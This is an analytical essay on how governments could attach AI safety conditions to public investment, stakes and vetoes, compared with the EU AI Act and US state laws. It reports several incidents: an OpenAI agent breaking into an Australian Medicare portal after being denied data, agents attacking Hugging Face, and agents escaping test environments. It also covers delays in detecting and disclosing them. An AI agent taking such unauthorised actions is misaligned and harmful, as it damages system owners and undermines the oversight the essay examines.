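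The government's decision can be defended on the grounds that the money was meant to get factories built, and withholding it from a company in trouble might have meant fewer of them. Reuters' *Intel amends CHIPS Act deal with US Commerce Department* (2025) notes that the change gave Intel more flexibility over the funds. But the same argument can be made whenever a government finances a company it wants to succeed. An AI fund with a national champion in its portfolio would be told that a three-month delay would let a foreign rival catch up.

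The government also ended up with less information. It lost the reports due under the agreement, and Intel announced at the time that the government's new shares came with no board seat and no governance or information rights.

The technology site Wccftech reported that TSMC, a much stronger company than Intel, threatened to give up its own $6.6 billion award if the government tried to turn it into shares. The report is second-hand, but it fits the acceptance rule. The government dropped the idea of a stake in TSMC, which could do without the money, while Intel needed the money and gave up nearly a tenth of the company.

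The Intel deal added one well-designed condition. The government holds a warrant, a right to buy shares at a fixed price, for 240.5 million Intel shares at $20 each. It can use the warrant only if Intel's stake in its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51%. This trigger is easy to observe and doesn't require proof that Intel acted in bad faith. According to Mint, the government's 433 million shares were recently worth about $41 billion, or $95 each. If Intel sold the foundry while its shares were at that price, the government could make a paper gain of about $18 billion at the other shareholders' expense.

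An AI fund could copy this by taking a warrant that it could exercise only if the developer released a model without the evaluator's certificate. If exercising it would cost existing owners $18 billion, even a one-in-four chance of the fund noticing and acting would make the expected penalty $4.5 billion, well above the $1.25 billion cost of a three-month delay. PRICE would then hold, although the fund had lent only $5 billion. A developer that intended to comply would lose little by granting the warrant, apart from the risk of a dispute over what counts as a release. But it has no reason to take that risk while other investors offer money without a warrant.

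### What an investor would have known about the Medicare breach

All of this assumes that the fund finds out about a breach, which can take time, as a case from Australia illustrates. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) was researching public spending on medicine. When a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, denied it some information, the agent broke in. OpenAI found no sign that it had seen patient records. It had reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

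The government later released almost 100 pages of emails and messages. The dates below come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* and are in Australian time.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
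| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

An ordinary shareholder would have learned of the breach on day 97. An investor whose contract required notice within three days of discovery would have known by about day 57. That is 40 days sooner, but still almost two months after the breach.

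Even an inspector with full access to OpenAI's records would have struggled to find the breach before the company did. OpenAI found it in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs, which began after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. The company was using about 7,000 specialised processors to search about 50 petabytes of data, which cost more than $500,000 a day, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. No fund's inspection team could repeat that search, but an inspector could have asked in June how OpenAI monitored agents with internet access, and might have noticed that the company wasn't catching break-ins as they happened. A duty to monitor agents, with records that the inspector can sample, is therefore easier to check than a duty to have no incidents.

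For 29 days after 12 August, OpenAI had the breach on record but hadn't told the agency. A new investor negotiating in that period would have depended on OpenAI to mention it. The usual protection is a warranty, a signed statement that the company has disclosed every serious incident it knows of, with a penalty if the statement is false. The warranty would need to define "serious" clearly, since the agency first rated this breach as low in impact.

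OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited to give notice because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He now thinks giving notice with partial information is better. The notice period in a contract should therefore begin when the company first suspects a breach, rather than when it finishes investigating.

The government's handling wasn't impressive either. OpenAI's email sat in a public inbox for security tips for almost 36 hours. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complaining about OpenAI's delay, but he also wanted to know why government systems had missed the breach. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the email. A fund that requires incident notices needs technical staff who will read them and know how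 to respond.

An incident that a developer reports to an investor may not become public. The head of information security at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing about a breach without mutual agreement. A state fund that learned of an incident privately might face similar pressure from its own government to keep quiet. If the developer were publicly listed, the fund would also hold inside information and generally couldn't trade on it.

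The sample condition would not have covered the breach. It applies only when a model becomes available outside the company, and the agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. A fund that tied its terms to product releases would have had no remedy.

### Which recipients a condition could bind

Funding conditions work best on recipients that can't easily replace the money, most clearly small firms. A start-up that needs $20 million and has two interested investors will accept an outside evaluation if the evaluator's bill is modest. Britain's £500 million fund for domestic AI start-ups could ask for this without risking much. Few of these firms train the most dangerous models, but some may later, and a small sum buys far more of a young company. The bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX held roughly 8% of Anthropic from a 2021 investment, and its administrators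 sold the stake in 2024 for a reported $884 million. Anthropic received about 133 times as much from its public offering and private placement in November 2026, and the buyers of those shares got less than 10% of the company on its fully diluted valuation. A fund that invests early should therefore set its safety terms then, and require its own consent to any change, because later investors may want the company to drop them.

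The largest developers depend less on public money than on computing power and whoever pays to build it. BOL News reports that Anthropic's cloud partners borrow to build data centres and buy chips, and that tighter credit could delay the capacity Anthropic has ordered. A government could guarantee some of those loans, promising to repay the lenders if the borrower fails. If a guarantee on $100 billion of loans cut the interest rate by 1 percentage point, it would save $1 billion a year, or $5 billion over five years. That is ten times the saving in the earlier example. The government would pay nothing up front, but it would be liable for up to $100 billion if AI revenues fell short. The borrower would often be a data centre company, so the contract would have to limit use of the building to developers with a valid safety certificate.

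State funds already have stakes in data centres. Mahendran and Kumar's *APAC sovereign investors move from caution to action on AI* reports that Australia's Future Fund owns part of CDC Data Centres, and MGX joined a $40 billion deal for the American operator Aligned. A fund that controlled a data centre could put safety terms in an AI developer's lease. A developer can replace $5 billion of capital in a week, but replacing a large site with a power connection takes much longer. A fund with a minority stake would first have to convince its fellow owners, who would lose rent if the developer went elsewhere.

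Insurance may be the best way for governments to attach safety terms to public money, because private capital doesn't offer a substitute. Anthropic told investors that the damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large to insure. A government could cover losses above a certain level for developers that accept inspection. A developer might decline the cover, since a true catastrophe would bankrupt it and leave other people with most of the loss. The offer would appeal more to its customers and lenders, who would still be there afterwards and could insist that the developer take it.

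## Public ownership of AI developers

A government with 1% of a company's shares can't outvote the founder, but it could try to own far more. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill of 18 June 2026 would put half of every large American AI company into a public fund. President Trump told TIME that he would not nationalise the AI laboratories, but when asked about taking shares in them he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that," according to Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*. How much either idea would improve safety depends on the rights that come with the shares.

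### Income, votes and vetoes

A stake in a company can bring its owner income, votes or a veto. Income comes from dividends and any rise in the share price. Votes let the owner help elect directors and decide questions put to shareholders. A veto lets the owner, however small its holding, block certain decisions named in advance in a contract or the company's charter, such as closing a factory.

Income from a company and votes in it can be held separately. Under a licensing rule of January 2026, the US government receives part of the proceeds when Nvidia sells certain AI chips to China, although it owns no Nvidia shares and so has no shareholder vote, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the company's seven directors but has no claim on the profits.

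The closest example of a government holding only a veto is the "golden share" in US Steel, which the Trump administration demanded in 2025 before it let Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. The share pays no dividend. It lets the government appoint one director, and US Steel needs the president's consent to move its headquarters, shift production abroad or, in some cases, close plants. In September 2025 US Steel announced it would stop processing steel at a plant in Granite City, Illinois. The Wall Street Journal reported that the commerce secretary told the chief executive the government would use its veto, and the company reversed its decision.

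With a veto, PRICE hardly matters, because a developer that needs consent to release a model can't accept a penalty and release it anyway without breaking the agreement. KNOWLEDGE, RESOLVE and AIM matter as much as before.

### The stakes Washington has taken, and those it has discussed

The government's biggest stake is the 9.9% of Intel that it received in August 2025 for $8.9 billion of funding it had awarded but not yet paid, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump seriously considering US equity stake in Nvidia, report says*. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* reports that the shares were worth as much as $61 billion before a recent sell-off. Intel announced that the government would vote with the company's board on most matters. If Intel trained AI models, the stake would give the government no way to hold one back.

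By late October 2026 the administration had announced 43 deals involving shares or warrants, at a cost of about $30 billion. At least 16 were with companies in metals, minerals and natural resources, 14 were in semiconductors, and others were in quantum computing. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* gives a slightly lower count. Different agencies struck the deals, and Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations told Mint that Washington has "many dealmakers and no chief investment officer". No one is responsible for deciding what the government should ask of its companies. Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, says the income has no assigned purpose either.

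OpenAI's Sam Altman raised the idea of state stakes in large AI companies with the Trump administration in early 2025, according to Investor.bg. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported early talks in which OpenAI suggested that the leading American developers each give 5% of their equity to a fund like Alaska's, which helps pay for the state budget. OpenAI's own 5% was then worth $42.6 billion (Ziady, 2026, *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*). It would be worth about $62.5 billion at the November valuation of $1.25 trillion. The reports describe a way to share profits and mention no board seats or vetoes. The Financial Times' sources thought a deal might need an act of Congress, and it was unclear whether other developers supported the plan. Anthropic and the administration denied discussing a stake in Anthropic.

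According to Blaze Media's *Big Tech plans 'universal basic income' fund* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, Anthropic intends to put 5% of its shares into a "public benefit fund" and to add 2% each time the company grows by another 50% above a baseline. The money could go to charities or directly to groups of people. The public would get some of the income but no say over the company. The details of the plan may change.

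| Arrangement | Income | Votes | Veto over named decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chip sales to China | Part of the proceeds | None | None |
| Intel | 9.9% | Mostly cast with the board | None |
| US Steel | None | One director | Moving the headquarters, moving production abroad, some closures |
| OpenAI's proposal | 5% of each developer | None reported | None reported |
| Anthropic's public benefit fund | 5% at first, run by the company | None for the public | None |
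| Sanders bill | 50% | 50% | None |

None of the six arrangements includes a veto over the release of an AI model.

The administration is still talking about new stakes. On 24 November Trump said it was "probably not too late" to take one in Nvidia, and Semafor then reported that officials regarded the idea as serious. The method is unclear, according to The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*, because Nvidia has no grants like Intel's for the government to convert. The same problem applies to OpenAI and Anthropic, so a government that wants their shares has to buy them, tax them away, or trade something for them.

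The US government may not need shares to get what it wants from AI companies. Nvidia's board reinstated its chief executive, Jensen Huang, on 23 November after Trump contacted the company personally and senior officials gave assurances about national security. In June the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 model to a few government-approved partners, according to a source who spoke to CNN. Export controls held up Anthropic's most advanced models until the end of that month. The government had no stake in any of these companies. It has far more influence over American developers than Norway's fund does, and most of that influence comes from its power to license, buy and prosecute.

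### What the Sanders bill would do

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, Sanders's bill in the U.S. Senate, would impose a tax that companies pay in shares. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would issue 100 new ones to the Treasury, halving every existing owner's percentage stake. The Treasury would get half of each class of share, including those with extra votes.

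The tax applies to any company with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI data centres, computing equipment for AI, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. These criteria are poorly suited to safety. A maker of warehouse robots above that threshold would have to give up half its shares, but a laboratory with no sales would give up none, however powerful its models. The American start-up Safe Superintelligence, for example, announced at its founding in 2024 that it would sell no product until it had built a superintelligent system.

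Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate their AI operations. The new AI company couldn't share directors with a non-AI company, enter joint ventures with one, or be owned by one. Google would have to give up its AI laboratory, which advertising revenue now helps finance. The laboratory would then depend more on outside investors, which might make it easier for a fund to influence.

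A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the shares. The president would choose four commissioners from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and three from lists drawn up by the Speaker of the House, subject to Senate confirmation. No more than four could belong to one party. The bill reserves seats for people with experience of labour, large funds, AI, privacy, and public safety or national security. The sponsor's summary, also called *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, describes the AI seat as one for "AI safety expertise". The bill requires only experience in the "development, deployment, or governance" of AI systems, so a former product manager without safety experience could fill the seat after two years away from the industry.

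The commission would have five goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The bill doesn't rank them, so public safety has no priority when they conflict.

Each year Congress could spend 5% of the fund's average market value, minus running costs, on payments to the public and on services such as health care and housing. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, published by Sanders's Senate office, estimates that this would pay every American more than $1,000 a year, which is consistent with 5% of $7 trillion, or $350 billion. OpenAI suggested that the leading developers give 5% of their shares. If the companies in Sanders's plan gave 5% instead of 50%, the payment would be about $100. Sanders told AP that supporters of the smaller offer wanted to "buy off the public", and he and Altman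 still disagreed substantially after they met.

Raising the cash would be harder than the estimate implies. Under the bill, no payout may require the fund to sell its shares, so the money would have to come largely from dividends, and most AI companies pay small ones or none. A dividend of 1% of the shares' value would yield $70 billion, or about $200 a person. To pay more, the commission would have to press boards for larger dividends, or sell shares voluntarily and no longer hold half of the votes. The government would have put in no money, but if the shares halved in value, the payments would halve too. Sanders's office nevertheless claims that the companies would bear any losses.

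### How the commission could block a release

The bill gives the commission no direct power over models, so it would have to work through the company's board:

1. The company tells its board that it plans to release a model, and a director chosen by the commission asks for the test results. American directors have a broad right to see company records, which ordinary shareholders lack. This is the bill's main contribution to KNOWLEDGE.
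2. The commission's directors find the results worrying and propose a delay until an outside evaluator has tested the model again.
3. The company's lawyers warn that the delay will hurt shareholders. The bill protects the directors here, because it makes public safety a proper purpose for them even when it conflicts with the company's financial interests.
4. The board votes.

Suppose the commission chose four of the board's eight members, and those four vote to delay a model's release while the other four vote against the delay. Under Delaware law, which governs OpenAI and Anthropic, a board normally acts by majority, so a tied motion fails. If managers already have the authority to release models, the release goes ahead as planned. If the company's rules require the board to approve each release, the same four votes are enough to block it. The bill has no clause on ties and doesn't require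 boards to approve releases.

The commission's first task would therefore be to get such a rule adopted. Shareholders can usually change a company's bylaws by majority vote, and the fund's half of the shares would probably be enough because some of the other owners never vote. At Meta's 2026 meeting, about 5.18 billion of some 5.62 billion votes were present. If a separate Meta AI company had the same owners and turnout, the fund would hold another 5.62 billion votes, or 52% of those cast. It would win even if Mark Zuckerberg and every other shareholder present voted against it. Zuckerberg's share of all the votes would drop from 61% to 30%, so the bill would end the founder control that lets him outvote small shareholders.

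Board elections would magnify the effect. Reason's *Bernie Sanders proposes AI tax to give everyone 1000 a month* (2026) says the number of public directors must be commensurate with the government's stake. But the text requires the commission to elect as many directors as its shares allow, and in most American companies the candidate with the most votes wins each seat. The commission could therefore fill the whole board with a slight majority of the votes cast, though in an exact tie it might fill no seats and the existing directors would stay.

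Exact ties are most likely at OpenAI and Anthropic, because at each company a single body has special rights to choose directors. If those rights belong to a class of shares, the Treasury would receive half of that class too. At Anthropic, the commission could probably win the three seats that ordinary shareholders fill, but it and the Trust would have equal votes on the other four. Until the two agreed, the Trust's existing directors would stay, and the commission's three directors would need support from one of those four to delay a release. At OpenAI, the commission might not be able to elect anyone without the foundation's agreement. A Delaware court can appoint a custodian if a deadlock threatens serious harm to the business, so a judge might have to settle the dispute.

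A bill could avoid all this by giving the public a slight majority. Abdul El-Sayed, who won Michigan's Senate seat in November, proposes in *First, Do No Harm* (Abdul for Senate, 2026) that the public appoint or elect 50% plus one of the directors at frontier AI companies. The Sanders bill itself includes an unusual way for the government to gain a majority, since a company that underpays the tax would have to hand over enough shares to bring the government's stake to 60%.

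A veto would be simpler still. If a developer's charter required the commission's consent to release a model above a stated level of danger, the commission would need one share and no board seats. Developers would resist granting a veto, but Nippon Steel accepted one because it needed the US government's permission to buy U.S. Steel. A developer that wants an export licence or a guarantee on its data centre loans is in a similar position.

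### The purpose bodies that already exist

Private bodies already hold this kind of power at the two best-known developers. Anthropic's Trust consists of people who have no financial interest in the company and choose their own successors, which protects it from both shareholders and presidents. It has power over who sits on the board, but it can't forbid a release. The Trust was already in place in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. The directors it had chosen may have thought the change was right, but outsiders can't check.

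The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, has more rights than Sanders's commission would. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the foundation received about 26% of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion, and kept the right to appoint and remove all the company's directors. One of the foundation's committees can require OpenAI to halt a release on safety grounds. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, sits on the foundation's board, according to HotNews.ro's *Senatorul american Bernie Sanders va declara Inteligența Artificială drept urgență națională*.

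The main doubt about the foundation is whether it has the resolve to overrule the company. In October 2025 the two boards had nearly the same members, who would have to reverse decisions they had helped to make. Another reason for doubt is that the nonprofit board tried to remove Altman in 2023 and failed after staff revolted. A public commission might face a similar revolt, and half the votes in OpenAI would give much less control if researchers threatened to leave for a rival.

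Unlike these private bodies, a commission would have to publish its votes every quarter, and it would cover every large developer, so a careful company would be less likely to lose business to a careless one. Its directors could also work with the private bodies, as the Anthropic example suggests. But the bill could weaken those bodies, because the Trust and the foundation could no longer choose directors alone. If a later commission cared less about safety, the public would have given up part of an existing safeguard in exchange for its seats.

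### The objections

*Reason* calls the tax "seizing property", and there is a serious constitutional version of this complaint. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes. Taxes usually don't count as takings, which is presumably why the bill takes the form of a tax. But in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay raisin growers when it made them hand over part of their crop. A demand for half of a company, including voting rights, looks more like that requirement than an ordinary tax. Supporters can reply that the company issues new shares, so no shareholder gives any up, but existing owners' percentage stakes would still fall by half. If the courts did require payment, the federal government would owe about $7 trillion, roughly what it spends in a year.

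The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, expects the bill to slow innovation and to replace competition on merit with competition for political favour. It doesn't estimate the size of these effects, but one clause in the bill gives it a strong argument. Sanders calls the tax "one-time", yet a company would owe the fund another matching share for every new share it issued, including those it gave to staff. Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion, half of it owned by the fund, and raises $50 billion from new investors. The company is now worth $1,050 billion and the fund still owns half, so the fund gains $25 billion without paying anything. Because the new investors insist on $50 billion worth of shares for their money, the earlier private owners' stake falls from $500 billion to $475 billion, in effect a 50% tax on the new capital.

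Developers would respond by borrowing more, which would add to the pressure to release models early. Sanders might not mind if development slowed, since he says the public must be able to "slow it down". But a tax on new shares is a clumsy way to slow development, because developers fund safety research and larger models from the same source.

American Action Forum also warns that public directors with the same goals would make rival companies behave alike. The bill forbids the commission from using its votes in ways that coordinate competitors' conduct, but the think tank doubts that anyone could enforce this. Even if the ban works, it is a problem for AI safety, because the most useful thing a common owner could do is impose the same testing period on every developer. A company that objected could argue that the bill forbids this.

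Moving abroad to avoid the tax would be harder than critics sometimes suggest. A developer that reincorporated overseas would still owe it if its old shareholders kept more than half of the new parent, or if its managers stayed in the United States along with a quarter of its staff, pay, assets or income. The rules exempt companies with substantial business in the new country. They would stop most moves that happened only on paper, but would do little to stop researchers from leaving to start a company elsewhere, and a tax that took half of any successful firm would give researchers a reason to leave.

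Norway's example supports public ownership of important companies, but it counts against Sanders's bill, which combines control and savings in one fund. Sanders's office cites Norway and Alaska as examples. Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that those funds invest revenue from resources the state already owned or controlled. Sanders argues that AI is a public resource too, because it was built on the public's writing and art. Norway also limits its fund to 10% of the votes in any listed company, so that the fund invests in businesses without running them. The Norwegian state holds its controlling stakes, including two thirds of the oil company Equinor, through a ministry instead.

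The most important safety objection is that a president could gain control of the commission. The bill allows him to dismiss commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but courts may not uphold that limit. In 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump dismiss members of several agencies with similar protection while their lawsuits continued. Even if the limit survived, the bill doesn't stagger the five-year terms, so one president could replace most of the commission at once. Whoever controlled it would have half the votes in every large American AI company. Trump told TIME that regulation could put AI companies out of business, so commissioners loyal to him would probably block few releases. His successor might want something else. *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* (Mueller, 2026) reports that progressives, looking ahead to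 2028, are already weighing how to use the government's existing stakes for their own goals.

### Prospects after the midterms

In a June survey, about seven in ten Americans said that AI companies should have to transfer half their stock to a public fund, according to Schena, who studies such funds. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, defend public stakes for their "civic dividends", which they think critics overlook. But Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes Sanders's bill as unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress, and the bill lapses when that Congress ends in January 2027.

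Sanders has since emphasized stopping AI more than owning it. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”* reports that on 2 December he called AI a "national emergency" in the Senate and demanded immediate action from Congress. HotNews.ro, citing Axios, reports that he plans to reintroduce a different bill in 2027, which would pause the development of advanced AI.

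## Capital allocation compared with direct regulation

The pause that Sanders wants would be direct regulation. By December 2026, the European Union and three large American states had AI safety statutes, though advocates of state funds often assume that such laws are missing or out of reach. A fund therefore has to offer something that those statutes don't.

### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties since August 2025 on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the Union. Those with the most capable models must also assess serious risks and report incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

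The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a company for breaking its duties intentionally or negligently, giving misleading information, refusing access to a model, or failing to take a measure the Commission has requested.

If a developer offers to reduce a serious risk while the Commission is examining it, the Act also lets the Commission make that offer binding. Anthropic's pledge to pause was not made binding in this way, though the Commission can use this power only if the developer makes an offer.

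In the United States, California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The main duties in Illinois's SB 315 start a year later. The Illinois law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, requires each large developer to publish a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company will judge whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. It must also cover security against theft and the company's internal use of its models.

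The law makes some voluntary commitments enforceable by penalizing a developer that doesn't follow its own framework. But the developer can change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. California's law already had both rules when Anthropic dropped its pledge in February 2026, and the company was free to do so because laws of this kind let a developer withdraw a published commitment if it does so openly.

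From 2028, Illinois will also require an independent audit every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither of the other two states requires one. The auditor has access to unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has substantially complied. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. DLA Piper (2026) describes a federal proposal to license independent auditors, and Virginia has ordered a study of the idea.

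### Enforcement so far

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office asked how developers use outside experts to test their models and how they monitor models after release. On 6 November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from test environments.

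The responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the companies had reported incidents but the Commission still had no overall picture. The Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said an investigation was a possible next step and that several American states were already investigating. On 24 November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still described the Commission's action as questioning. None of these accounts reports a fine.

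The first legal dispute may be about whether the Act applies to models that a company is still testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who says it does only if the model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market. If they are right, the Commission has little power over some of the incidents it is asking about.

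### The same tests for both

| Test | EU AI Act | US state laws | State investment fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market | Developers of very large models that people in the state can use | Companies the fund owns or offers money to |
| What triggers action | A breach of duty, or obstructing the Commission | A missing or false document, an unreported incident, or a breach of the company's own framework | Whatever the mandate or contract says |
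| Access to information | Documents and the model itself | Published reports and confidential incident reports; audits in Illinois from 2028 | Public information, unless a contract gives more |
| Largest sanction | 3% of turnover or €15 million; restrictions on market access | $1 million, rising to $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois | Selling the shares, or the remedies in a contract |
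| Speed | A fine has to wait for preliminary findings and a reply | The attorney general has to win a civil case | Listed shares sell quickly, but an investigation can take years |
| Hearing and appeal | A right to reply; the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine | A court decides | Usually none for a sale; a court or arbitrator for a contract |
| Reach across borders | Foreign developers that serve the EU market | Foreign developers with users in the state | Any country where the fund can invest |
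| Ease of reversal | A new EU law | A new state law, or a federal law that overrides it | New instructions from the owner, or a renegotiated contract |

The law does better on most of these tests, but it isn't always much more permanent. The EU has already postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring from August 2026 to December 2027. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. The change did not affect the fines for general-purpose models. It took about eight months from the Commission's proposal to the new law, whereas Norway's parliament suspended all the fund's ethical exclusions in less than two weeks.

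### What a fine costs

For a developer with a turnover of $40 billion, the largest EU fine is 3% of turnover, or $1.2 billion. Exclusion by a fund of Norway's size would cost a developer selling $100 billion of new shares about $7 million a year. The fine is roughly 170 times that annual cost.

Like any other sanction, a fine deters a breach only if the expected penalty exceeds what the developer saves by committing it. Suppose a delay would cost the developer $1 billion, and the Commission has a 50% chance of noticing a breach and a 50% chance of acting on one it notices. The expected penalty from a $1.2 billion fine is then only $300 million. To deter the breach, the combined chance of detection and enforcement would have to exceed 83%. Virkkunen's remark about learning of incidents from the press suggests that it is well below that.

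Fast growth weakens the fine further because the 3% applies to the preceding year's turnover. A developer that took in $40 billion last year and takes in $80 billion this year would pay at most 1.5% of this year's turnover.

Restricting a model's access to the market may be a stronger sanction. Suppose the developer earns a quarter of its $40 billion annual revenue in the EU and keeps half of that after running costs. If the Commission kept all the developer's models off the market, the developer would lose $1.25 billion of profit every three months. This is about the same as the maximum fine, but the loss would recur each quarter until the developer complied.

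The American penalties are tiny by comparison. A first violation costs at most $1 million, less than the $7 million a year that exclusion by the fund would cost. No large developer would delay a valuable release to avoid a fine that small. The company would probably worry more about the publicity from a bad audit, or about injured people's lawyers using the audit against it. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalties, and the New York and Illinois laws expressly give private citizens no right to sue under them, according to Wilson Sonsini.

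### The case for capital

One advantage of a fund is that the government already owns it and can use it without a new AI law. Tomei and colleagues add that critics say AI regulation harms growth and competition, whereas market mechanisms come with their own incentives and enforcement.

A fund usually needs new instructions before it can apply a safety criterion or offer cheap loans, and Sanders's fund would need an entire statute. The built-in enforcement that Tomei and colleagues describe works when investors expect a risk to cost them money, but a fund that gives up returns for the public good needs someone to keep ordering it to do so. Without new legislation, a fund can do little more than publish its expectations of companies, question them and vote its shares.

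The argument that capital can act abroad is also weaker now that AI law reaches across borders. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says the three state laws in effect cover every major frontier developer in the world, because people in those states can use their models. A company can escape such laws by leaving the market, but few would give up California or the EU to avoid publishing a report.

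The case for using a fund instead of regulation is strongest for a small, rich country. Norway has fewer than six million people, so a developer would lose little by leaving the Norwegian market, but Norway's fund owns more than 1% of Meta. Those shares get Norway a hearing that its domestic market wouldn't, but little more, as its votes at Meta show. A small country would usually do better to adopt a larger market's rules, as Norway often does with EU law through the European Economic Area.

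The strongest of the three arguments is that a fund can reward good conduct. Regulators mostly punish bad conduct, so a developer that meets the legal minimum has no legal reason to do more. A fund could pay for longer tests or guarantee loans for a secure data centre. A regulator can reward good conduct a little, since the Commission must take account of a developer's commitments when it sets a fine, but it can't offer a careful company anything it wouldn't get by obeying the law.

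However, rewards cost public money, and a government can pay them as grants or tax relief without running an investment fund. They also don't reach reckless developers that raise their money elsewhere, whereas a law binds those developers too.

### What happened when the US governed by deal

American officials tried governing by contract on a large scale in 2008, when banks began to fail and the government had no general procedure for rescuing or closing the big investment banks. In March they helped JPMorgan buy Bear Stearns. In September they took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and let Lehman Brothers go bankrupt. A day later they agreed to lend the insurer AIG $85 billion in exchange for almost 80% of the company.

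The law professors Steven Davidoff and David Zaring named this approach in "Regulation by Deal" (2009). Its abstract, which appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Davidoff & Zaring on the government's response to the financial crisis*, describes a team of mostly investment bankers that stretched the law without ever truly breaking it and didn't always value consistency. Davidoff and Zaring think the law still gave the deals a structure, but the law professors Posner and Vermeule doubt that it constrained officials very much. They point out that the Treasury asked Congress for $700 billion with open-ended discretion over how to use it.

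The approach had successes. *Transactional Administration* (Davidoff Solomon and Zaring 2018) cites an estimate that the government paid out $623 billion in the rescues and got back $698 billion, though it cautions that the profit may disappear after adjusting for the risk that the investments would fail. Even so, a government that had waited for ordinary rule-making in September 2008 would have acted too late.

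They object to making deals the normal way to govern. Their most basic objection is that a deal isn't a general rule. Lehman's managers had seen the government help Bear Stearns but couldn't know whether it would help them. An AI developer would face similar uncertainty if each fund wrote new safety terms for each investment. A fund can largely fix this by publishing standard terms in advance, although those terms would still bind only the companies that took its money.

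The people affected by a deal also get no hearing. In 2008 the government revealed its deals only after concluding them, and courts in New York and Delaware declined to intervene in the sale of Bear Stearns. This objection has less force when a fund sells shares, because no company has a right to a particular shareholder. It matters more when a fund publicly accuses a developer or demands its money back. A fund could let the company reply first, as Norway's council did before recommending an exclusion.

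Unequal treatment is harder to fix. An investor has to choose between companies and can reasonably offer better terms to a safer one. But a fund also tends to be more lenient with its largest holdings, as Norway's was. The law treats companies differently too, but it places heavier duties on larger ones. Illinois, for example, requires much less of a developer with under $500 million in revenue.

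Davidoff Solomon and Zaring also worry about policy made by contract, because Congress can't easily supervise it and courts may refuse to review it. A rival that never competed for the deal usually can't challenge it, and the company that signed may put up with the terms rather than fight the government.

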